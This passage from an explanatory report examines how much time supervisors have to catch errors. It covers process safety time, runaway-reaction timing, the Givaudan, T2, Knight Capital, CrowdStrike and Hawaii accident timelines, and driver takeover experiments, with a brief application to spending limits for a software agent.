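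Either starting point gives the right answer if the engineer uses it consistently. An engineer who counts from the failure must include the 11 minutes in the response time as detection, just as the bookkeeper's response to a wrong payment includes the wait until evening, while one who counts from the alarm must leave them out of both the response time and the time available. In the trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), Fluor engineers separate the two periods by defining process safety time as the time to reach the trigger point plus the time available to respond. They call the second part the key figure for designing a safety function.

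Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, gives a practical reason for preferring the later start, which is that the moment of the initiating event may be impossible to determine. A heat exchanger that slowly clogs has no obvious minute of failure, but everyone can agree on when the temperature passed 80 °C. The drawback is that a clock starting at the alarm doesn't cover errors that never set one off. This omission is serious for slow supervision, because much of the delay comes before anyone notices the error.

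According to Marszal, the committee plans to rewrite the requirement in the next edition using a new term, maximum equipment response time, which is the time from when the sensor reaches its trigger value to when the harm occurs. The committee also expects to keep the older term because so many engineers use it. Marszal hoped the new edition would appear in 2026. The set of current standards that IEC (2026) published on 13 February still contained the 2016 edition, with the old requirement. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61511?* describes a third edition only as "already under consideration".

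### How much time to leave over

After calculating the time available, engineers have to decide how much of it a response may use. A common rule of thumb is that an automatic safety function should take less than half the time available. Dearden calls the rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores the type of equipment and how many years the equipment will be in service.

His alternative asks how much slower the equipment will become. Valves stick as deposits build up, and sensors respond more slowly when they are dirty. If a function takes t<sub>0</sub> seconds when new and slows by a fraction g each year, then after n years it takes about

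t<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gn</sup>

seconds. This figure must still be less than the time available, after subtracting any delay from an imprecise trigger setting. A function that takes 10 seconds when new will take about 12 seconds after ten years if it slows by 2 per cent a year, the value Dearden suggests for valves and sensors in clean conditions. The 50 per cent rule would demand 20 seconds. That is the right answer only if the equipment slows by about 7 per cent a year, a rate that Dearden finds disconcertingly high. Over 20 years at that rate the function would take 41 seconds, and the rule would be too lax.

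Marszal also rejects the requirement to respond in half the time. He says the whole function only has to be faster than the maximum response time, and most are much faster. By his figures, a sensor and a logic unit each need a fraction of a second, and a valve closes at roughly one inch a second, so Kenexis usually specifies 10 seconds for the complete function. The Fluor engineers estimate a response of 15 to 60 seconds for the automatic trip in their case, which protects old refinery piping from steam that is too hot for it. A person who needs 20 minutes takes 120 times as long as the 10-second function.

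Despite Dearden's argument, there is still a case for a margin when a person does the work, because operators' times vary from one occasion to the next. Chang's factor of two for long tasks would justify a rule of about half, if the estimate is for a typical crew and the plant wants 95 per cent of responses to finish in time. For short tasks, Chang's data show a much wider spread, so half may leave far too little margin, even though the same rule can be too strict for a clean valve.

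### What an operator's response is worth

Engineers also need to know how often an operator's response will fail even when there is enough time. They use layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a fault by the probability that each protection layer fails. Suppose a reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, and the reactor will explode if nobody intervenes. An operator who fails to respond correctly one time in ten reduces the expected frequency to one explosion in 100 years. Adding an automatic trip with the same failure rate reduces it to one in 1,000 years.

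Plants usually assume that an operator will fail one time in ten, so they count the operator's response as a tenfold reduction in risk. Under *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the UK safety regulator HSE, a plant that claims a larger reduction must make the alarm, the equipment and the operator's response meet the standard for safety instrumented systems.

The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently, and operators complicate this because they can have several roles. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) explains that an operator can start an accident, act as a separate protection layer, or form part of a safety function. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) does not count an operator as a protection layer in an accident that the same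 operator started. If an operator opened the wrong valve because of tiredness, distraction or faulty instructions, the same cause is probably still present when the alarm sounds. Shared equipment creates a similar problem, because an alarm that depends on the plant's control system can't protect against a failure of that system.

Bridges also says the operator should have more than 5 minutes if the whole response happens in the control room, and more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. The time allowed should be at most half the process safety time, and the operator must be out of danger by the end of it. Bridges counts from the moment the measured quantity reaches its alarm value to the point of no return, rather than to the accident. Detection, decision and action must all fit within that period.

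These figures are minimums, and a real response often takes longer. For a clear alarm in a simple process, Bridges allows 5 minutes for the decision. For a complex process he allows 10, based partly on nuclear data in which control-room staff had a 90 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis after 10 minutes and 99 per cent after 40. Suppose a fault takes one minute to show up, 10 to diagnose and 6 to correct in the field. The response takes 17 minutes, so the half rule requires at least 34 minutes of process safety time. EEMUA's 20 to 30 minutes is closer to Bridges' 5 or 10 than it looks, because a 10-minute response in the field already implies a process safety time of 20.

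Bridges estimates failure rates by starting from a very low rate for constantly practised tasks and multiplying it by factors such as fatigue, communication and training. In his worked example, an operator who practises a response twice a year fails about 8 per cent of the time, which is just low enough for the tenfold credit. If the operator had only about two-thirds of the time the task normally takes, his method would multiply the failure rate by ten, to about 80 per cent, which is far too high for the credit. Plants can check such estimates by timing operators in drills.

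If operators find a problem only by walking round the plant every four hours, Bridges counts at least four hours for detection, however quickly they can fix it. If the fault is new to them and they have to work out what it is, he gives no credit for their response. The tenfold reduction applies only when operators recognise a known signal and carry out a response they have practised.

The bookkeeper's evening check falls slightly short of this standard with a 24-hour hold, because about 11 per cent of wrong payments get past it. A 27-hour hold would let it reduce wrong payments by more than a factor of ten. But if the bookkeeper also entered the wrong account number in the supplier list, the check is not independent of the mistake, and Bridges would give it no credit for catching that payment.

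### Runaway reactions

The formula for the column assumes a fairly steady rise, but in some chemical reactions the rise accelerates itself, like the spread of errors in the customer records. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a booklet from the Swiss chemical industry's safety commission, states that warming a reacting mixture by 10 K usually makes it react two to three times as fast. The reaction stays under control as long as the plant removes the heat. If the cooling fails in a large vessel, almost all the heat stays in the mixture, and a runaway reaction can begin.

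Chemical engineers measure the time available with the time to maximum rate, the period from the loss of cooling until the reaction is running at its fastest. If no heat escapes, it is approximately

t = cRT² / (qE).

Here c is the heat needed to warm one kilogram of the mixture by one degree, T is the starting temperature in kelvin, and q is the heat each kilogram gives off per second at that temperature. E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the reaction responds to temperature, and R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/mol·K.

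At the start, the mixture warms at a rate of q/c degrees a second. A rise of RT²/E degrees makes the reaction about 2.7 times as fast. The time to maximum rate is how long the mixture would take to warm by RT²/E degrees if it kept warming at its initial rate. In fact it warms faster and faster as the reaction accelerates, and by the end of that time the temperature has risen sharply.

A mixture with c = 2,000 J/kg·K, E = 100 kJ/mol and q = 1 W/kg at 373 K (about 100 °C) warms at first by only 1.8 degrees an hour. A rise of 11.6 degrees makes it react 2.7 times as fast. The time to maximum rate is 11.6 ÷ 1.8, or 6.4 hours. If the process ran 20 K cooler, the mixture would give off only 0.16 W/kg, and the time to maximum rate would be about 36 hours.

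| Temperature of the mixture | Time to maximum rate |
|---|---|
| 80 °C | 36 hours |
| 90 °C | 15 hours |
| 100 °C | 6.4 hours |
| 110 °C | 2.9 hours |
| 120 °C | 1.4 hours |
| 130 °C | 41 minutes |

Read from top to bottom, the table also describes a single runaway that starts at 100 °C. After three and a half hours the mixture has warmed by only 10 degrees, and an alarm set at 110 °C leaves the operators nearly three hours. An alarm at 130 °C leaves 41 minutes. ESCIS notes that runaways in general begin very slowly and that staff who recognise one early have considerable time to act, but that in the last phase the mixture can release practically all its energy in an instant.

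Measurements on real mixtures show a similar pattern. *Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process* reports a time to maximum rate of 24 hours at 95.7 °C for one reaction mixture, 8 hours at 105.4 °C and 1 hour at 126.9 °C. An increase of about 31 °C therefore shortens the time from a day to an hour. For the mixture in the next step of the process, the time was 24 hours at only 37.9 °C.

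Francis Stoessel, a Swiss specialist in thermal safety, uses these times to rate how likely a runaway is. In *Thermal Process Safety* (2020), he classes the probability as high if the time to maximum rate is 8 hours or less, medium if it is between 8 and 24 hours, and low if it is 24 hours or more. The example mixture is in the high class at 100 °C and in the low class at 80 °C. Stoessel explains in *Assessment of runaway probability*, an article in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, that engineers use the chance of regaining control as a substitute for runaway probability because no direct measure exists. The scheme therefore assumes that somebody will use the available time well.

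Stoessel also values the measure because plant staff can understand it. Before 1992, he recalls, a typical safety report might have stated that a decomposition releases 10 W/kg at 150 °C. Few production managers could tell from that whether the process was dangerous. Stoessel instead states that the mixture will explode in less than an hour. With the values of c and E used above, the formula gives about 50 minutes.

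As with the customer records, the point of no return comes before the harm. Suppose the plant has an emergency cooling system that can remove 10 W/kg. The example mixture gives off that much heat at about 129 °C, roughly 45 minutes before the reaction reaches its maximum rate. If the cooling starts later than that, the reaction produces heat faster than the system can remove it. An alarm at 120 °C sounds 1.4 hours before the maximum rate, so operators have about 40 minutes to start the cooling. The vessel may also burst before the reaction reaches its maximum rate if the pressure rises faster than the relief system can relieve it.

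Forty minutes would satisfy EEMUA's recommendation, but Stoessel is stricter in one of his examples. The supply of cold water to a reactor fails once a year, with a 20 per cent chance that this happens in the dangerous last two hours of feeding. One in a hundred of the resulting vapour releases ignites, so without protection there would be an explosion about once in 500 years. An interlock that stops the feed cuts the risk by a factor of ten, and a relief valve cuts it by a factor of 100. Together they reduce the expected frequency to about one explosion in 500,000 years. An operator who hears a temperature alarm can also start emergency cooling with city water, but Stoessel leaves this response out of his calculation, so any success by the operator would lower the risk below his estimate.

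Running the example process at 80 °C instead of 100 °C adds almost 30 hours to the time available, more than any training programme could save by making operators faster. ESCIS also recommends this kind of change because a measure that only makes an accident less likely can fail or add complications of its own, whereas a process that goes to a safe state by itself does not depend on anyone's response.

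### Applying the method to software

The arithmetic works for software when errors build up in something measurable. Suppose an AI agent rents computing power for €5 a minute. The firm receives an alert when the bill reaches €200, and a bill of €500 would do serious harm. The time available is (500 − 200) / 5, or 60 minutes, so staff who can respond to the alert within half an hour should be able to stop the agent in time. As in a plant, it matters when the clock starts and whether the supervisor is independent of the error. Car makers already use a similar measure for their electronics. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* likens the "fault tolerant time interval" in the car industry's safety standard to process safety time.

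But the result depends on the agent spending €5 a minute. In a chemical plant, the heater's power and the flow of material limit how fast the pressure in a column can rise, and engineers can simulate the worst case. An agent that rents one machine now may rent fifty a minute later, and at €250 a minute the same €300 lasts 72 seconds. The firm can use old logs to see how quickly its agent has spent money, but past spending doesn't set a maximum, and nobody has equations that could simulate the agent's next decision the way engineers simulate a plant. To get a dependable figure, the firm has to impose a maximum rate itself.

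Many errors also have no obvious limit. A vessel has a rated pressure, but there is no agreed number of confidential e-mails that a firm can safely send to the wrong people. Somebody has to set the limit, and for the salary list in the earlier example the only sensible choice is zero.

The greatest difficulty is that many of an agent's actions do not build up gradually. Pressure in the xylene column has to pass 0.9 barg on its way to 5.3, so an alarm at 0.9 always sounds before the column reaches its limit. When an agent wrongly pays out €8,000, the supervisor's screen shows nothing unusual beforehand, and the whole amount goes at once. This leaves no intermediate value at which to set an alarm and no rate of change from which to calculate the time available. That time depends instead on what happens to the payment after the agent sends it.

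## Accident reports from plants and automated software

Accident reports record what people did with the time they had, whereas engineers who calculate the time available assume that operators will recognise an alarm and know what to do. Reports on two chemical explosions, a stock-trading failure, a faulty software update and a false missile alert give enough detail to construct the same timeline for each: when the error began, when its first sign appeared, when people recognised it, when they acted, when it became too late, when the harm came, and how long recovery took.

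### Runaway reactions at Givaudan and T2

In November 2024 a reactor exploded at a caramel-colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, owned by the flavour company Givaudan. The explosion killed two employees and seriously injured three others. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the accident minute by minute in *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026).

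The factory made the colouring by heating sugar syrup in a closed vessel, where the sugar gave off heat and carbon dioxide as it reacted. A valve in the vent pipe let out just enough gas and steam to hold the pressure at 12 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, or about 0.8 bar. The escaping steam also carried away heat. At 14:39 the valve closed, and it stayed closed even though the control computer signalled it a minute later to open. The CSB could not establish why.

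The mixture had not yet reached its target temperature of 300°F (149°C), so the control system kept heating it for another eight minutes. At 14:48 the system turned on the cooling water. The temperature rise slowed briefly and then sped up again, because the decomposing sugar was producing more heat than the cooling coils could remove. Unless somebody could free the valve, the reactor had probably passed its point of no return by then. The control-room screen marked it in red at 14:52, after the operators had noticed the abnormal readings.

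At 14:54 a maintenance technician tried to turn the valve with a wrench, but it would not move. The emergency relief valve opened in the same minute, and the pressure fell briefly before climbing again. The pressure passed the reactor's safe limit of 75 psig at 14:55, and the temperature passed its limit of 355°F (179°C) at 14:56. The reactor burst at 14:57:41. The last recorded pressure was 237 psig, more than three times its safe limit.

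The slow start was misleading. In the first eight minutes the pressure rose from 12 to 34 psig, less than 3 psi a minute. At that rate it would have taken another 15 minutes to reach 75 psig, but it took only seven or eight. Over the last few minutes the pressure climbed by an average of at least 45 psi a minute. Stoessel's times to maximum rate describe the same pattern.

People could still have escaped after it was too late to save the reactor, as they did at the Teton dam. The factory's written procedure told staff to pull the fire alarm and evacuate if they could not control the reaction and the pressure was nearing the safe limit, but nobody pulled the alarm. Key operations staff did not know the limits or what to do when a reactor exceeded them, and the factory had set no alarm at those values. Two operators and two technicians were still in a control room 40 feet (12 metres) from the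 reactor, trying to find the fault, when the explosion brought the room down on them. The two people killed were a technician who had been working on the problem and a rail operator who was there only because his desk was in the room.

The CSB calculates that staff would have had about 3.5 minutes to leave if somebody had pulled the alarm when the pressure reached 75 psig. That figure is based on the pressure reaching 75 psig at 14:54:04, but the timeline in Appendix B of the same report lists 14:55, which would have left less than three minutes. Either interval would probably have been long enough for people who left at once, but would have allowed little time for discussion.

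Under Bridges' rules, a plant could not have relied on these operators to save the reactor, because they had never seen temperature and pressure behave this way. The whole accident also lasted less than EEMUA's 20-minute minimum.

The company had much longer to learn about the danger. In 2012 the factory's previous owner, D.D. Williamson, tested the ingredients of a different product and found that they heated themselves and produced gas. It fitted larger relief valves to the two reactors that made that product, but did not test its other recipes. The manager who led the tests left in 2017. In 2021 the company installed the reactor that later exploded, copying the relief system of an older one without any record of how the designers had sized it. The CSB found that the relief system would have needed to be four times larger.

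Staff at T2 Laboratories, a small chemical company in Jacksonville, Florida, recognised a problem and asked for help, but had about ten minutes left. On 19 December 2007 the company was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive. According to the CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the operator probably started the cooling at about 360°F (182°C), as the procedure required, but the temperature kept rising. At 13:23 he had a colleague phone the two owners, who were off site, to report a cooling problem and ask them to return.

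One of the owners, a chemical engineer, went to the control room and then to the reactor. He told a worker he expected a fire, motioned employees to get away, and returned to the control room. At 13:33 the reactor exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds (about 640 kilograms) of TNT. The explosion killed him and three employees and injured 32 people, 28 of them at neighbouring businesses.

In laboratory tests for the CSB, a second reaction, between the sodium in the mixture and the solvent, began above 390°F (199°C), and the pressure in the sealed test cells rose by about 32,000 psi a minute. At that rate, pressure would go from 400 psig, where T2 had set its relief system, to the reactor's rated 600 psig in less than half a second. The CSB concluded that once the second reaction had started, a relief device with that setting was unlikely to protect the reactor, whatever its size. The point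 of no return was therefore at or below 390°F, at most 30°F above the temperature at which the operator was supposed to start cooling. Exactly when the mixture reached that point is unknown.

The ten minutes are counted from the telephone call, so the time from the cooling failure was longer. But the operator could do little in that time. The procedures then in use had no instructions for a loss of cooling, although earlier versions had told operators to open the water supply and bypass valves fully. The site had a backup water supply, but it was not immediately available.

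T2's earlier experience may have made the call to the owners seem sufficient. Three of the first ten batches had become unexpectedly hot, one in an uncontrolled reaction, and staff had dealt with each problem as it arose. The CSB found that employees expected that the owner could control any future incident. His business partner had run about 110 small test batches while developing the process, but never above 380°F, ten degrees below the temperature at which the second reaction begins.

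### Why Knight Capital could not cancel its trades

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

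The error began in late July, when a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market and missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the old code. On 1 August, a setting meant to activate the new software activated the old code on the eighth server, which then kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold.

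The first sign came an hour and a half before any harm. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 e-mails that named the old code and reported an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Soon after the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but the account combined trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

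Technicians looked for the fault while the software kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because those servers still held the old code, and new customer orders now activated it there too. Restoring an earlier version is a common first response to a software failure, but it helps only if that version is safe to run.

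By the time Knight stopped the orders, the software had made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight could cancel an order only before it was filled. After that, Knight had a contract with another party, who might already have sold the shares on. Undoing the trades would have taken shares or money away from people who had made no mistake. Exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices, but Knight's main error was the number of trades, and many of the prices would have looked ordinary. The SEC found that the prices of 37 out of 154 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

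Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It could close these positions only by making further trades at whatever price the market offered. It lost more than $460 million, about 7 per cent of the two positions combined, or roughly $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. Knight could offset the faulty trades but could not restore the earlier state. Those trades had also changed the prices that other investors paid and received, and closing Knight's positions did not compensate the investors who had lost money.

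Each trade became binding as it took place, so there was no single point of no return. Staff could still prevent further trades by disconnecting the system, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do that. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, which Knight had not linked to any automatic control. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have exceeded that limit in about a second, which is too fast for a person to respond but not for an automatic stop.

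### Withdrawing a cause without undoing its effect

Stopping the software prevented more bad trades but left Knight with the earlier ones. Similarly, a short error at CrowdStrike caused a long outage because withdrawing a faulty file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives new files describing threats to look for. The company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, but by then more than eight million machines had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

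For each machine, the time-to-harm was too short for a supervisor to step in between the file's arrival and the crash. The file caused the software to read beyond the memory it was meant to use. The company, quoted by SecurityWeek, said that machines that had received the file were exposed to this fault at the next routine notification between programs.

After the withdrawal, machines that had not crashed were no longer at risk from the fault and would keep working normally, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. But a machine that crashed every time it started usually could not stay running long enough to download the corrected file. Someone had to start it in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file, often in person.

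Restoring the machines took far longer than withdrawing the file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that on the afternoon of 29 July the number of connected Windows machines was about 99 per cent of its level before the update, which is within the usual weekly variation. That was nearly 11 days after the release, or about 200 times as long as the file had been available. The number may have recovered earlier, but the gap is so large that the exact date hardly affects the comparison.

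If machines crashed at a steady rate, about 100,000 did so each minute. Withdrawing the file ten minutes sooner would then have spared about a million machines, but would not have restarted any that had already crashed. The crashes were reversible, since people eventually got the machines working again, but most of the harm was the interim loss while airlines, hospitals and shops could not use their computers.

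On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency falsely warned the public that a ballistic missile was on its way. The means of correcting the alert still worked, but nobody had prepared to use it. James Wiley, a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), described the sequence of events to the commissioners in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (2018).

At 8:05 a supervisor started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message to the officers on duty. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise", repeated three times, but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer later reported in writing having heard only "this is not a drill" and believing the threat was real. At 8:07 this officer selected the live alert from a menu. The software showed a confirmation prompt, which was little protection against somebody who believed that a missile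 was coming. It did not require a second person to agree.

The agency learned of the mistake at 8:08, when the officer's phone sounded the alert, and at 8:09 its director told the governor that the alert was false. At 8:12 staff used the alert software to cancel further transmissions, which signaled other equipment to stop repeating the message. The cancellation did not remove the message from phones and televisions that had already displayed it or notify anyone that they were safe.

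Staff then telephoned county agencies and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed their own lines. They posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. The governor shared it four minutes later and has said he could not do so sooner because he did not know his Twitter password. At 8:27 staff met to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems. They reached the federal emergency agency on their second attempt, and everyone on the call agreed on the type of message within 45 seconds. An official began writing the correction at 8:31, and it went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert.

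Recognising the mistake took about two of those 38 minutes, so instant recognition would have saved very little. A prepared correction could have saved perhaps half an hour, since staff were already using the alert software at 8:12. The agency had not anticipated a false alert and had no procedure for one. It has since written a template for corrections and now requires two officers to validate every alert and test.

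The correction limited the damage but could not undo the fear people had already felt or fully restore trust in alerts. Lisa Fowlkes, who headed the FCC's public safety bureau, told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (2018) that the alert caused widespread panic and that the long delay made it worse. She added that it damaged the credibility of future warnings, which could be dangerous in a real emergency.

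To undo an error's effects, people need a way to reach what it affected. CrowdStrike normally reached its customers' machines through the software that was now crashing them. Hawaii's agency could still reach the phones but had no correction ready to send. Switching off a payment agent after a wrong transfer prevents the next mistake but does not recover the money.

### Too little time, or time that nobody used

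The table puts the five cases side by side, in local time except for CrowdStrike, which is in UTC.

| | Givaudan | T2 | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error begins** | 14:39, vent valve closes | Before 13:23, cooling fails | Late July, technician misses one server | 04:09, company releases faulty file | 8:07, officer sends alert |
| **First sign** | 14:39, pressure exceeds its setting | Before 13:23, temperature keeps rising | 8:01, first error e-mail | Soon after 04:09, machines crash | 8:08, officer's phone sounds |
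| **Recognition** | By 14:52, but not of the cause | By 13:23, but only of a cooling problem | Soon after 9:30, but not of the source | Before 05:27 | By 8:09 |
| **Action** | 14:48, cooling starts; 14:54, technician tries the valve | 13:23, operator has the owners called | Staff remove the wrong software; orders stop at about 10:15 | 05:27, company withdraws file | 8:12, staff cancel repeats; 8:45, they send a correction |
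| **Point of no return** | Reactor: probably by 14:48. People: shortly before the explosion | At or below 390°F, time unknown | For each trade, when it takes place | For each machine, when it crashes | For each person, on seeing the alert |
| **Harm** | 14:57:41 | 13:33 | From 9:30 | Soon after 04:09 | From about 8:07 |
| **Recovery** | Two dead; factory demolished | Four dead; factory destroyed | Loss of over $460 million | About 99% of machines connected by 29 July | Correction after 38 minutes; trust damaged |

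At Knight and CrowdStrike, each trade and each crash happened too fast for people to prevent, though they could stop the harm from spreading. T2's operator had at least ten minutes, but he needed working cooling equipment more than a faster response. If the valve at Givaudan was truly stuck, then for most of the 18 minutes the staff there also needed working equipment more than a faster response.

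At other points in these accidents, people had enough time to act, but nobody knew it was running out. Knight had 89 minutes between the first e-mail and the opening of the market, which should have been enough to keep the faulty server disconnected even before anyone found the fault. At Givaudan, the control system kept heating a closed reactor for eight minutes while the pressure was already too high. Later, control room staff could see the pressure passing 75 psig but did not know they should leave at that pressure.

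More time alone would probably not have been enough in those cases. The e-mails to Knight's staff could have started at midnight and still gone unread. If the people who receive a signal don't recognize it as a warning, they won't detect the problem until something more obvious happens, such as an explosion or a multi-billion-dollar position.

Three of the companies also had warnings months or years in advance, when they could have stopped and made changes without time pressure. T2 had seen unexpected heat in its first batches almost four years before the explosion, and D.D. Williamson had its test results 12 years before. Ten months before its large loss, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. The SEC criticised the firm for correcting that fault without checking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

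### Accidents that never reach a report

All five cases fit the claim that slow supervision fails when people cannot catch or undo an error in time, but investigators chose these cases because something had gone badly wrong. Nobody stopped these errors before they did harm, so a collection of such accidents will always seem to show that the response was too slow, even if supervisors elsewhere stop nearly every error.

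The CSB, for example, investigates chemical releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. If operators at a plant notice a closed vent valve after two minutes and open it, the board has no accident to investigate. Suppose operators in one industry face 1,000 runaway reactions and stop 990, while operators in another face 20 and stop 10. Ten plants explode in each industry. The investigations might read much the same, although operators succeeded 99 per cent of the time in the first industry and 50 per cent in the second.

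Larger collections of accidents have the same limitation. An earlier CSB study, summarised in the T2 report, counted 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, with 108 deaths. About 35 per cent were runaway reactions. The study counted only serious accidents, so it doesn't measure how often operators prevented them.

Reports on a failure occasionally describe earlier successful interventions. The public knows about T2's early batches only because the 175th exploded. Those batches also show that a successful intervention may not be good evidence of safety. Staff controlled the first unexpected reactions, and the company then made larger batches without investigating the hazard.

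Fowlkes told Congress that US authorities had issued more than 35,000 wireless emergency alerts in about five years. The Hawaii alert was one notorious mistake among so many, which suggests that grave errors are rare. But we can't tell from the total how many other alerts were wrong, or how often an officer noticed a mistake just before sending an alert.

Knight's 97 e-mails are easy to pick out in hindsight because investigators knew what to search for. To judge whether an attentive employee would have acted on them, we would also need to know how many similar messages the staff received on mornings when nothing happened. The 2012 tests at Louisville are hard to judge for the same reason. Other companies may have ignored equally worrying results without having an accident, and nobody has had reason to look through their files.

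This objection is weaker when the people involved had a rule to follow. Under Givaudan's written procedure, staff were to leave as the pressure approached 75 psig, so they did not have to foresee the explosion. The CSB's criticism of their training therefore does not depend on knowing how the accident ended. Its estimate of 3.5 minutes for an evacuation is less certain, because it assumes somebody would have pulled the alarm the moment the pressure reached the limit.

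Accident reports also contain little information about unnecessary stops. A rule strict enough to prevent these accidents would also stop some plants and trading systems that were in no danger, and investigators do not count those cases. Hindsight makes it seem obvious that staff should have evacuated before an explosion or disconnected a trading system before a loss. A second officer can prevent a false missile alert, but might also delay a real one when people have only minutes to take shelter, and that delay could cause severe harm.

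The evidence behind the five accounts varies too. The CSB had surveillance footage and process data from Givaudan, and could repeat the reaction in a laboratory. CrowdStrike investigated its own failure. The officer who sent the Hawaii alert refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said his colleagues therefore could not fully judge whether the officer had really believed there was a missile. The times of the Hawaii messages are well established, but the explanation for the first message rests largely on a written statement.

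Accident reports are most useful for showing how a particular safeguard can fail. A single case is enough to prove that a company can withdraw a faulty file within 78 minutes and still leave its customers without working computers for days. To find out how often people notice errors in time, researchers also need to record the successes. They can do this in an experiment, where they decide when each error occurs and observe everyone who has a chance to catch it.

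## Experiments on how quickly people notice and intervene

Researchers have run more of these experiments on drivers than on any other kind of supervisor. In a typical study, a volunteer sits in a simulated self-driving car, perhaps reading or watching a film, until there is a signal to take over because of an obstacle ahead. Researchers usually measure takeover time, the time from the signal to the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals.

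### Touching the controls and understanding the road

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from under a second to almost 20. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and when the signal was a sound or vibration instead of only a light. They were slower if they had been holding a phone or tablet. Conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread, so a task that slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more.

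Most studies of drivers taking over from automation put them under time pressure. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from 2 seconds to nearly 26.

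Drivers seem to need several times as long to understand the traffic around them as to touch the controls, though the two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, and then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. Their accuracy improved with clip length up to 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

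Drivers can also see a danger without realising that they have to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track until it failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one of them (28 per cent) crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits.

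A newer meta-analysis, Weaver and DeLucia's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (2022), pooled 51 experiments to measure both how fast people respond and how well they drive after taking over. People performed worse if they had been doing something else, especially something that made the same demands on them as driving. Showing them extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference. The evidence that a longer warning helps was weak.

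### Why the slowest responses matter most

Average response times are a poor guide to whether supervision works, because harm occurs when the response is late. Suppose a supervisor's median response time is 3 minutes, 95 per cent of responses finish within 12 minutes, and the time-to-harm is 5 minutes. The median response leaves 2 minutes to spare, but we can infer only that between 5 and 50 per cent of responses come too late.

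A more exact answer requires assuming a shape for the distribution of response times. They often roughly follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. With these figures, the curve gives a mean of 4.3 minutes, which is also below the 5-minute time-to-harm, yet 27 per cent of responses are late. The time-to-harm would have to be nearly 9 minutes, about three times the median, for at most one response in ten to be late.

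| | Median response | 95% finish within | Late if harm comes at 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3 minutes | 12 minutes | 27% |
| Faster typical response | 2 minutes | 12 minutes | 20% |
| Fewer very slow responses | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 11% |

Cutting the median response time by a third helps less than halving the 95th percentile. Practice or a clearer screen may speed up ordinary responses, but the slowest ones often have other causes, such as an alert that reaches someone who is asleep or off sick. In those cases, a second person on call would help more than a better screen.

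The 95th percentile in the example is four times the median. Chang reported ratios of up to six for control-room crews, so the example is not extreme. A designer most needs the 95th percentile, which an experiment that reports only a mean leaves out.

### Timed drills for plant operators

Plant engineers usually count how many responses finish in time, which avoids the question of what shape the distribution of response times takes. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, report drills at three chemical plants, in Texas, Canada and Malaysia. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and the time allowed, then timed the response. The drills were run on all shifts, mostly with little warning.

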